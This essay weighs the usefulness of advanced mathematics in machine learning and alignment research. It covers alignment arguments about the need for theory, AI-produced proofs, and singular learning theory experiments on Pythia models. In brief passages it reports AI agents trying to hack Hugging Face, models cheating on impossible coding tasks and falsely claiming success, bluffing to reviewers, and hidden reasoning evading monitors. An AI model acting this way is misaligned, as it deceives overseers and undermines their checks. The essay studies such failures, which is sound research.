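Of the six tests, the fit test was the most useful for the effort it took. It separates optics from war, grid cells from language models, and Roman-Empire from the university web pages, and someone could have applied it in each case before most of the work began. It did not help with category theory. The work test needs a finished method, but running the control may take only an afternoon. For sheaf networks, the control exposed the weakness of the explanation better than any argument about the theorems had.

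The restatement test is good at identifying formalisms that have produced no tool, such as the war model and the theory of all architectures. Once there is a tool, the test mostly shows whether users need to learn the theory. The approximation test is the worst of the six at predicting usefulness, since UMAP, K-FAC and µP all do badly on it and people use all three. Both tests still matter to anyone who wants to improve a tool, as the work on speeding up UMAP showed, or to rely on its guarantees. A guarantee proved for the exact method may not hold for the version people run.

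The prediction test applies to few of the formalisms, because most made no predictions that could have failed. It deserves a lot of weight where it does apply. µP passed it on a large model within a few years of the theory, long before anyone could prove the central claim.

Elegance, generality and the number of theorems did not help to separate the useful mathematics from the rest in these cases. Thom's theorem is far more beautiful than the calculation behind µP but was less useful, though rotational symmetry was both elegant and useful. Generality can even be a disadvantage, because a language that can describe every architecture gives no reason to prefer one of them. Proving more theorems doesn't make their premises true of a real system, as the work on sheaf diffusion showed.

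### Few cases, hindsight and long delays

With six tests and only eight cases, some combination of tests would probably sort the cases well by luck. The scores also rely on hindsight. Anyone who knows how catastrophe theory ended can easily fail it on fit, but in 1975 a defender could have replied that the smooth function for social behaviour was still to be found. A better trial would score a set of young formalisms now and compare the scores with the results in ten years.

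The selection of cases may also make advanced mathematics look more doubtful than it is. Formalisms that never gained users often have no critiques or ablations, because nobody bothers to run controls on them. Mathematics such as probability and linear algebra is missing from the table because it succeeded so completely that people no longer think of it as a formalism whose value was once uncertain. The remaining cases are those prominent enough to attract scrutiny and uncertain enough to need it.

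Delay may be the most serious difficulty. In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced the citations that connect 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. About 80% of the papers that received any citations were eventually connected to a patent, typically in two to four steps, and mathematics was among the fields furthest away. Citations are a crude measure of influence, and patents are only one kind of useful result. But if mathematics usually reaches applications through other people's papers, the lack of a direct application after three years is weak evidence that a piece of mathematics isn't useful. The evidence would be stronger if researchers in neighbouring fields had not used it either.

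In *The Better Lesson?*, Rieck makes this point against the scale test. Yann LeCun described convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere in an image, in 1989. They overtook the established methods of computer vision only in 2012, after graphics processors made them practical to train. A reviewer in the 1980s could have extrapolated the growth of computing power but could not have known that hardware built for graphics would suit these networks so well. Rieck argues that LeCun's work lacked scalability by the standards reviewers now apply to topology. He thinks it is an unintentional double standard to compare a new idea with methods that have had decades of engineering, and that people can see the bitter lesson only in hindsight.

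This is a strong objection. Convolutional networks are also equivariant, so their mathematical structure took 23 years to succeed. And if reviewers reject ideas for failing to scale, they prevent the work that might have proved them wrong, so their mistakes never show up in the record. Rieck concedes, though, that not all topological methods are computationally efficient yet.

Rieck proposes separating practical scalability on today's hardware from scalability in principle. A method that is a hundred times too slow may become practical with better chips. But in the basic form of persistent homology, the number of pieces grows exponentially, which no plausible chip could handle. Rieck also distinguishes tools that observe a model from tools that change how it works. The first kind should pass the scale test more easily, since a measurement that takes an hour is practical if people need it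 once a week. He and his colleagues estimated how many dimensions a language model's representations of words locally occupy, and used this to tell when further training would be wasteful.

But convolutional networks were useful on small problems early in those 23 years. LeCun's 1989 network read handwritten digits from postal codes, and in the 1990s banks used its successors to read cheques. Images also have the structure that convolution assumes, so of the six tests, only scale would have counted heavily against the networks. The example therefore supports patience with a formalism that works on small problems but is too slow for larger ones. It gives less support for patience with one that has yet to beat a well-tuned baseline anywhere, and nobody has counted how many of those went just as long without succeeding.

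## Whether alignment is an exception to the record

Nearly all of the record so far comes from work where a failed attempt costs little. When a sheaf network loses to its baseline, its designers have wasted some computing time and can try something else. Some alignment researchers argue that their problem is different, and that it needs mathematics more as a result. Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

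1. People can't learn by trial and error from some of the failures of very capable AI systems.
2. Tests on present systems support conclusions about future systems only through a theory.
3. A theory good enough for this must be mathematical.
4. The record of mathematics in ordinary machine learning therefore understates its value for alignment.

Different people defend different steps, and each step has serious critics.

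### Failures without a second attempt

Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, argues that for at least some parts of a system's design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain that other sciences can recover from mistakes more easily. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. But a developer with an over-optimistic safety assessment might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic.

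Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, draws the opposite lesson from the record. Nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude hacks and intuition, and he expects alignment to go the same way. He wants researchers to set up experiments on current models that reproduce the central difficulty of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. One reply is that alignment research is too different from work on capabilities for the comparison to hold. Making a model more capable takes only one method that works, and researchers can see right away whether it does, whereas making a model safe requires finding all the ways it could go wrong, including ways that appear only in models nobody has built yet.

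The reply seems right about the worst failures, but alignment researchers also work on many others. Developers can observe sycophancy, correct it and check again. They can also learn from some serious incidents. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the platform Hugging Face, and that investigators could read transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to do it. He adds that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would make such an investigation harder. The record of ordinary machine learning is still a fair guide for tools aimed at failures like these, and the exception covers only failures that people could not undo.

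A first attempt can follow a lot of practice. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first try, after years of trial and error on easier flights. So the argument depends on how much researchers can learn about stronger systems by practicing on weaker ones.

### Slow cannonballs and fast ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the case for theory in a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but neither Newton's laws nor calculus. The engineers want to reach the Moon, and the theorists insist on first working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The cannonball problem matters, though it looks like a distraction, because people who can't solve it don't understand motion at great heights and speeds well enough to aim a rocket.

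A calculation about cannons illustrates the theorists' worry. Suppose gunners who have tested only slow shots find that a ball fired at speed $v$ lands at most $v^2/g$ away, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 100 metres per second, that is about 1 kilometre. The rule assumes flat ground, but the Earth's surface curves away by only 8 centimetres over that distance, too little for a gunner to notice. At 7,900 metres per second, the same rule gives a maximum of about 6,400 kilometres. In fact, a ball fired horizontally at that speed, above the air, never lands. It falls 4.9 metres in the first second, but the Earth's surface curves away by the same distance over the 7.9 kilometres the ball travels, so the ball gets no closer to the ground. More tests with slow shots would have made the gunners more confident in the wrong answer.

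Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argues that experiments are important but that people need theory to know what they can safely infer from them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that people extrapolate without theory all the time. Shah's example was that Kosoy had made a sandwich that morning from ingredients in a slightly new arrangement, without needing mathematics. Kosoy replied that people have good instincts about food, that a good sandwich is a matter of human taste, and that a bad one does little harm. With AI, Kosoy argued, instincts that evolved for other purposes may be useless for understanding a new kind of mind, and some mistakes might be too harmful to make even once.

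Kosoy also acknowledges that deep learning had impressive successes with only modest use of theory, because its practitioners could rely on so much trial and error. This is probably the best explanation of the record in the earlier sections that still leaves room for alignment to be an exception.

But every extrapolation rests on an assumption, which doesn't have to be mathematical. "A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching will behave differently when it thinks no one is" is a theory in plain English, and it suggests an experiment. The cannonball example shows that people need the right assumptions, but not that those assumptions must be equations.

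### Momentum and fitness

Kosoy also argues that mathematics makes reasoning easier to inspect. Other people can check each step, and so can the writer, who may otherwise believe something for reasons they are not aware of. Mathematics also leads researchers to prefer explanations that are simple in themselves over those that merely feel natural to humans, so they may reach the right conclusion from fewer observations, which matters when observations are dangerous to collect. Kosoy expects less benefit from numerical precision, since alignment researchers will mostly have only order-of-magnitude estimates to put into their models.

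The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn makes a related argument about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. He thinks making it reliable on large models may require a much more general theory of deep learning. His example is algebraic topology, where students have to work through dull details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle, before they can calculate anything interesting about unfamiliar shapes. He concedes that mathematicians tend to seek out questions their methods can answer, and that mathematical physics may have succeeded because nature suits mathematical description in a way that a trained network doesn't.

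Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, put this doubt more sharply. He suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Both concepts are useful, but only momentum has a simple equation. No biologist can write one for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

If so, mathematics might still apply to it, but less usefully. The Price equation, for instance, holds exactly but could not forecast which training runs would turn sycophantic. A theory of intelligence could also be exact and still reveal little about the next system. Ngo has since said that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, but it is still worth asking whether his comparison applies to a given formalism.

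Shah worries instead that a theory of safe AI has to start from assumptions about complicated things, such as people and what they want, whereas theorists in physics aim to describe observations. He would become more optimistic if he saw a mathematical definition of safety that captured the idea without "passing the buck". For example, defining a safe AI as one that does what its user would want on reflection passes the buck to "on reflection". He would also accept a program that reported whether a given AI system was safe, even one that needed unlimited computing power, provided he trusted the result.

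This standard is lenient because it requires no practical method. It would also be useful early, since researchers can propose a definition long before they can compute anything with it.

### Which theory?

If all three premises are true, alignment needs some mathematical theory, but not necessarily sheaves, category theory or infra-Bayesianism (Kosoy's own theory of how an agent should reason when its models are incomplete). A supporter of any of these could use the same argument to defend their choice.

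The cannonball example also illustrates this. The gunners' rule was mathematical, precise, and consistent with every test they had made, but it was wrong about the case that mattered. Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue know which theory the characters need because Newton found it long ago. Alignment researchers, like the characters, don't yet know which theory they need.

If people get only one attempt at alignment, choosing between formalisms becomes harder, because a wrong theory is as hard to correct as a wrong guess, and the theorems may have made everyone more confident. The fit and prediction tests should therefore count for more in alignment than in ordinary machine learning. It is fair to excuse a formalism meant for future systems from beating today's baselines, but its assumptions usually imply something about existing systems too, and its supporters can state those implications in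 advance and check them.

A correct theory would also solve only part of the problem. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that Newtonian mechanics would help people reach the Moon, but notes that many of the other problems were at least as hard. In its version of the analogy, the Future of Life Institute treats reaching the right destination, building a rocket that flies safely, and choosing where to land as separate tasks.

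David Manheim defends mathematical research on alignment without relying on any one theory to succeed. He argues that many of today's safety experiments investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier, and that nobody knows how long the field has. He concedes that such research is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years. This is a reasonable case for funding a variety of theoretical work. It gives less support to the formalisms themselves, because Manheim says their links to later research are often conceptual. If later researchers needed only the idea, a plain-language version would have served them as well.

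### When proofs become cheap

All of these people wrote when a hard proof could take years. Becker-Kahn worried that careful mathematics was so slow that engineers would change their methods before the theory caught up. Mathematics has quickly become faster since then. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November using the company's internal models.

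The cost has fallen too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs.

AI has made deriving results, the second of the three steps in applying mathematics, much easier, which helps the formalisms in some ways. A researcher no longer needs years of study before deriving anything in an unfamiliar theory, so trying one is less risky. If a research programme rests on a false conjecture, an AI may find a counterexample in an afternoon, and the researchers can move on. The two-team experiment behind the restatement test might also become practical, with copies of one model on both teams, although it would be hard to stop the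 second team from using what the model learned about the formalism in training.

On the other hand, a long list of theorems is now even weaker evidence that a formalism is useful. It used to at least show that capable people thought the work was worth their time.

Proofs that are easy to produce also don't lead straight to applications. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. One result is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. The usual method takes about $n\log n$ steps for $n$ numbers, and he gives the new one as $n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, this saves less than one step in a trillion. Aaronson thinks dismissing the results for this reason would be a mistake. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas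 in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value, but a human or an AI still has to understand them first.

### Choosing what to prove

A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one people meant. OpenAI included a complete proof in the checking language Lean with 42% of its results. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Levine describes the same problem with his imagined tool for proving inequalities, which might correctly prove something weaker than the mathematician wanted.

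Mathematicians can close this gap by comparing the formal statement with the original, but alignment researchers often have no original to compare it with. Suppose someone defines an honest assistant as one that never asserts a sentence it considers less than 50% likely to be true. An AI might prove that some training method produces honest assistants in this sense, and Lean would accept the proof. But the assistant could mislead people by choosing which true sentences to say. A person or a model would have to notice this by thinking about the definition, and the proof doesn't help with that.

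Some definitions are missing. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) thinks that many open problems in alignment theory are either ill-defined or too hard. One example is the question of what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so researchers have to use philosophical arguments to decide what properties an answer should have. The commenter wants problems that are precise enough to work on and still have some relevance to AI.

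The largest bet on AI-assisted theory is Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026. In August it announced that it had been awarded a $160 million grant. Its founders want to use AI systems for both mathematics and experiments, so that each can expose errors in the other. They believe that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which automated research to pursue. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that theorists have more sources of ground truth than researchers who only try to raise a score.

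Resolution's founders are more modest about what the proofs will cover. They aim to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. They describe their future theories and proofs as "toy", expect that experiments will always add something, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also plan to support several kinds of theory at once, so even people who accept most of the argument for putting theory first don't rely on it to choose a formalism. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) says that the team, which studies the theory of goal-directed systems, joined partly to speed up its research with AI, but the writer isn't sure how much this will help.

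Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which gives the most detailed account of how such research could go wrong. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as judging what a result implies about a real system. On fuzzy tasks, AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They may also bluff when a task has no good answer. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A request for a simple definition of safety could also have no good answer.

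In early 2025, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, described this problem with proofs in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*. Models gave him plausible-looking arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove, and he took longer to catch the error with each new model. His fallback was to ask for a version that a computer could check. Models have since become far better at proofs, and the fallback works well, but it doesn't extend to definitions, which limits the claim that theory has more ground truth. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that empirical alignment research is comparatively easy to evaluate because it resembles normal science, and that some other alignment research is harder to evaluate.

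A large amount of evidence can also be misleading if it all depends on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. For example, suppose the chance that the model is doing so starts at 50%. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, passing all ten lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every model pass, passing all ten lowers it only to about 9%.

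If a definition of safety is wrong, even a hundred theorems about it won't show that a system is safe. AI can at least help test the definition. Before paying for theorems, a funder could ask for a serious automated search for systems that meet the definition but are plainly unsafe. Such a search could expose a bad definition within days, though finding no such systems wouldn't prove the definition right.

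## Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter values produce the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it, and alignment researchers, many of them at Timaeus, now apply it to neural networks. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to early steam engines, which people used before they had the science to prevent disasters. Hoogland hopes the theory can connect training data to the structures that form inside a model, and those structures to how the model behaves on new inputs.

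### Counting the parameters that matter

Classical statisticians measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters, $d$. After $n$ data points, they expect a fitted model's loss on new data to exceed the lowest possible loss by about $d/(2n)$. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) considers a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits. The formula gives an excess loss of 5, but guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. The formula doesn't strictly apply here because it assumes far more data than parameters. Still, such networks recognise new digits well, which counting parameters can't explain.

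Two assumptions behind the count are false for neural networks. The first is that no two parameter settings give the same model, an assumption the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). But in many networks, doubling all the numbers that feed a neuron and halving the weights that carry its output onward leaves every prediction unchanged. The second is that the Fisher information, which measures how strongly predictions respond to small parameter changes, isn't zero in any direction. Models that break either assumption are called singular.

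The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, replaces $d/2$. To define it, take all the parameter settings near the trained one whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be their volume. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. If $\lambda$ is low, many nearby settings do almost equally well.

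With the loss $u^2+v^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1, the classical value for two parameters. With the loss $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss below 0.01 form a strip of area 0.39, and those with a loss below 0.0001 form one of area 0.04. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 divides the area by only about 10, so $\lambda$ is 1/2.

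This difference matters to a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. The free energy of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. Watanabe proved that for large $n$ it is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. With 10,000 data points, $\log n$ is 9.2, so lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 1/2 lowers the free energy by 4.6. Since $e^{4.6}$ is about 100, the learner favours the solution with the lower $\lambda$ by roughly 100 to 1 if both have the same loss. The other solution could make up for this only by having an average loss at least 0.00046 lower.

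So far, the Fisher information would have given the same answer, because $(u+v)^2$ is curved in exactly one direction. The theory's algebraic geometry is needed for losses whose curvature is misleading. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parts that back each other up. The output is $a+b-ab$, and training sets both parameters to 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If $u$ and $v$ are the changes from the trained values, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. This has no curvature in any direction at the trained point, so the Fisher information is zero, but $\lambda$ is 1/2.

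### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate $\lambda$ by letting the parameters wander around their trained values $w^*$ and recording how far the loss rises. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the formula as

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the data and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the parameters back. The sampler takes gradient descent steps with random noise added, and a weak pull of strength $\gamma$ keeps it near $w^*$.

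Without the pull, the formula counts directions correctly when the loss is quadratic. The parameters wander less far in a steep direction than in a shallow one, but the loss rises by the same average amount, $1/(2n\beta)$, in both. Each curved direction therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate, and each flat direction adds nothing. With the pull, a direction of curvature $\mu$ adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

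This is close to 1/2 only if the curvature outweighs the pull, so the estimate depends on settings that the researchers choose.

### Skalse and Murfet on generalisation

Skalse doubts that the theory explains why neural networks generalise, because a low $\lambda$ need not belong to a simple function. The counterexample is a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4.$$

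If the only data point is (1, 1), the constant function 1 and $x^4$ both fit it, and most people would guess the constant. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lower $\lambda$, since its parameters can vary in more ways without changing the function.

This particular example doesn't quite work. Once there is enough data to identify the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, whether its value is 0 or 1, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for both functions. But a machine with one parameter makes the same point:

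$$f(x) = x^4 + \theta^3(1-x^4).$$

Every function in the family passes through (1, 1), and the family runs from $x^4$ at $\theta=0$ to the constant 1 at $\theta=1$. Near $\theta=0$, changing $\theta$ by 0.1 changes the coefficients by only 0.001. Near $\theta=1$, a change of about 0.0003 has the same effect. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/6 for $x^4$ and 1/2 for the constant, so the learner favours $x^4$, the more complicated function.

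Murfet was also unsure about the polynomial, but accepted that such machines exist. He replied that $\lambda$ measures how much more information it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, not the length of the shortest description of the function. He then separated two questions, the first being how a model with so many parameters can generalise. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, because the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner is about $\lambda/n$, and $\lambda$ can be far below $d/2$. The remaining gaps include the assumption of unlimited data and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

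The second question is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't answer this. It only changes the question to why networks have a low $\lambda$ on natural data. Skalse said this was exactly the criticism. Both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding sudden changes during training, and much of the later work is about training rather than generalisation.

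### Doubts about the limit

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory is correct for any fixed network given enough data. But in the worst case, the amount needed may grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so a real network might never have enough.

The theory also needs the loss to be exactly flat in places. If the loss is $u^4$, then $\lambda$ is 1/4. If a slight imperfection adds $0.0001u^2$, that term is larger than $u^4$ very close to zero, so $\lambda$ jumps to 1/2. Yet with far fewer than 100 million data points, the sampler would still give an estimate close to 1/4. That estimate may describe the network as it is well, but it isn't the $\lambda$ in the theorems.

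One of Vaintrob's examples is a network that learns to add numbers as on a clock face. A different theory, borrowed from the physics of many interacting particles, correctly predicts the network's free energy, and no single flat region accounts for it. Another example is approximating a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. Singular learning theory works if the matrix has a few large components and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks, the components range gradually from large to small, and Vaintrob calculates that treating the small ones as zero gives an answer that isn't even roughly right.

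Vaintrob admires many of the field's experiments but considers them thermodynamic. They measure how a network's loss responds to noise, much as a physicist measures heat capacity, and they would make sense even without singularities.

### Reading a model and shaping it

The early experiments used $\lambda$ to follow training. Researchers found that changes in $\lambda$ mark stages of learning in small transformers, and that measuring it separately for each attention head distinguishes heads with different functions. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that in networks trained on clock arithmetic, the estimate distinguishes networks that have memorised the answers from those that have learned a general method. *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?*, a sceptical essay, says the hope behind such work is to find "a magic, noise-tolerant number" that reveals when a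 model has formed a meaningful circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation).

Susceptibilities provide more detail than a single number. Researchers sample parameter settings as before, but vary only one component $C$, such as an attention head. For each sample they record the rise in overall loss, $\phi_C$, and the loss $\ell_{xy}$ on one particular word $y$ after a context $x$. The susceptibility is

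$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

It estimates, without retraining, how the component's freedom to vary would change if that word in that context were slightly more common in the training data.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 words in context, using Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The words fell into 510 interpretable clusters. For example, full stops that end sentences were in a different cluster from decimal points, and multiplication asterisks were separate from those that mark emphasis. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of them also matched features from sparse autoencoders, an established method that splits a model's activations into many simpler parts. This agreement is good evidence that the clusters are real, though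 it doesn't yet give users of sparse autoencoders a reason to switch to susceptibilities.

Patterning reverses the calculation. Researchers choose a change that they want inside the model, $d\mu$, and solve for the smallest change in the training data, $dh$, that should produce it:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities and $\chi^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that such a table has.

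Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, which helps a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. They used susceptibilities to identify the words most closely tied to the circuit, then trained new models with three million parameters, giving these words zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. With zero weight, the circuit hardly formed. With four times the normal weight, it formed earlier, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This confirms the prediction, but many of the selected words were repetitions, so anyone who knew what the circuit does could have chosen similar words without the theory.

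In their second and more impressive experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". As in the coin game, a model could therefore classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Both solutions have zero training loss, so by the free-energy formula a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower $\lambda$. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise $\lambda$ for one solution more than for the other. They then made more examples of each kind and trained 100 models on each modified data set.

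| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on $\lambda$ | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise $\lambda$ for nesting | As intended | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise $\lambda$ for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

On the left-out strings, models score close to 1 if they check the nesting and close to 0 if they count. Both data sets moved the models in the intended direction, and the first turned all 100 into counters. The second worked through a different mechanism than Wang and Murfet had planned, perhaps because they made large changes to the data and the equation is exact only for tiny ones. Still, they changed how models behave on unfamiliar inputs by adding examples on which the two rules agree. A developer who wants one of two indistinguishable solutions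 needs a way to do this.

### A billion parameters

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues compared the theory's measurements with independent evidence about what each part of a larger model does. They used Pythia-1B, whose developers released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training). The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings with four types of nested brackets. The finished model was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening another bracket, which was usually allowed.

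Pythia-1B has 144 components, of which 128 are attention heads and 16 are larger blocks, one in each layer. Ji and colleagues first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components. As one check, they removed the activation directions that seemed to record which brackets were open. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

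They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints by slightly changing each component's parameters in random directions, within a region where the model's predictions stayed almost the same. They also measured each component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions changed when they set its output to zero. The Fisher trace in the table is the sum of the Fisher information over a component's parameters. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures rank everything in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

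| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ estimate and causal effect, finished model, bracket strings | 0.64 |
| $\lambda$ estimate and causal effect, finished model, natural text | 0.16 |
| $\lambda$ estimate and Fisher trace, finished model, bracket strings | 0.997 |
| Change in Fisher trace and change in the component's own causal effect | 0.51 |
| Change in Fisher trace and change in the typical component's causal effect | 0.50 |
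| Change in Fisher trace and change in a random other component's causal effect | 0.26 |

The last three rows compare each checkpoint with the next, after adjusting for factors such as the model's overall loss. The correlation of 0.51 is weaker evidence than it looks for using geometry to watch circuits form, because a component's geometry tracked the typical component's causal effect almost as well as its own. Most of the relation is therefore a trend across the whole model. Ji and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, turning a component's output up or down slightly and recording how strongly the predictions responded. Changes in this response had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect. A close match is to be expected, since turning an output down a little is a small version of switching it off, but it is still a hard baseline for $\lambda$ to beat.

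Ji and colleagues also separated curvature's contribution to the $\lambda$ estimate from the rest. The first correction beyond curvature is quartic, so it grows with the fourth power of the parameter change. Across 33 components at 28 checkpoints, its median size inside the region where predictions are preserved was 0.032% of the curvature-based estimate, and it was below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. For these measurements, a researcher could use the Fisher information and ignore the rest of the theory.

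Part of this result follows from the set-up. Almost any smooth function is approximately quadratic over a small enough range, and the figure of 0.032% comes from changes of about 1% of a weight's typical size. With changes of 40%, the quartic share rose to 9.5%, but many of the altered models no longer made the same predictions. The study also mostly varied one component at a time, which can't detect the kind of redundancy in the $u^2v^2$ example. The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer can compensate for one another, so removing them together does far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing them together. Someone monitoring a model component by component could miss a capability that several components share.

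The drop from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text is a more practical worry, although it is based on only 177 brackets, and Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on artificial strings. The correlations also depend on how the parameters were scaled. Another reasonable scaling gave 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The exact $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so this is a weakness of the estimate. All the results come from one model and one task.

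### Applying the six tests

Neural networks are singular, but that alone isn't enough for the theory to pass the fit test. A single value of $\lambda$ is only meaningful if the data clearly pin down some directions and not others. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the number of directions that counted as pinned down grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in the measurement's sensitivity and never levelled off. This is the gradual decline without a gap that Vaintrob described.

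The usual sampler did badly on the approximation test. In Pythia-1B, chains with standard settings moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and all of them left the region where predictions are preserved. With the smaller of two step sizes, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although $\lambda$ can't be negative. A pull strong enough to keep the sampler inside the region made it insensitive to the loss. Researchers have applied such estimates to models with up to nine billion parameters, so compute is less of a problem for the scale test than knowing what the estimates mean. Patterning has not been tested on models that large.

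Yet the faulty sampler's estimates tracked how well the model encoded the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which the careful measurements missed. The correlation over training was 0.46, but the estimates did not show when that ability changed. As with K-FAC, a method may be useful for reasons its theory does not cover.

The simplest version of the work test keeps only the curvature, which loses almost nothing for single components. For pairs of components, the terms beyond the Fisher information added a little. They had a correlation of about 0.15 with the way two circuit components interact, compared with 0.05 for control pairs, and this held on three fresh sets of inputs. The restatement test has a similar result, since the Fisher trace ranks components almost exactly as the $\lambda$ estimate does and can be computed without algebraic geometry. Skalse makes the same complaint about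 generalisation, arguing that the theory needs an extra assumption, that networks favour simple functions, which would explain generalisation by itself.

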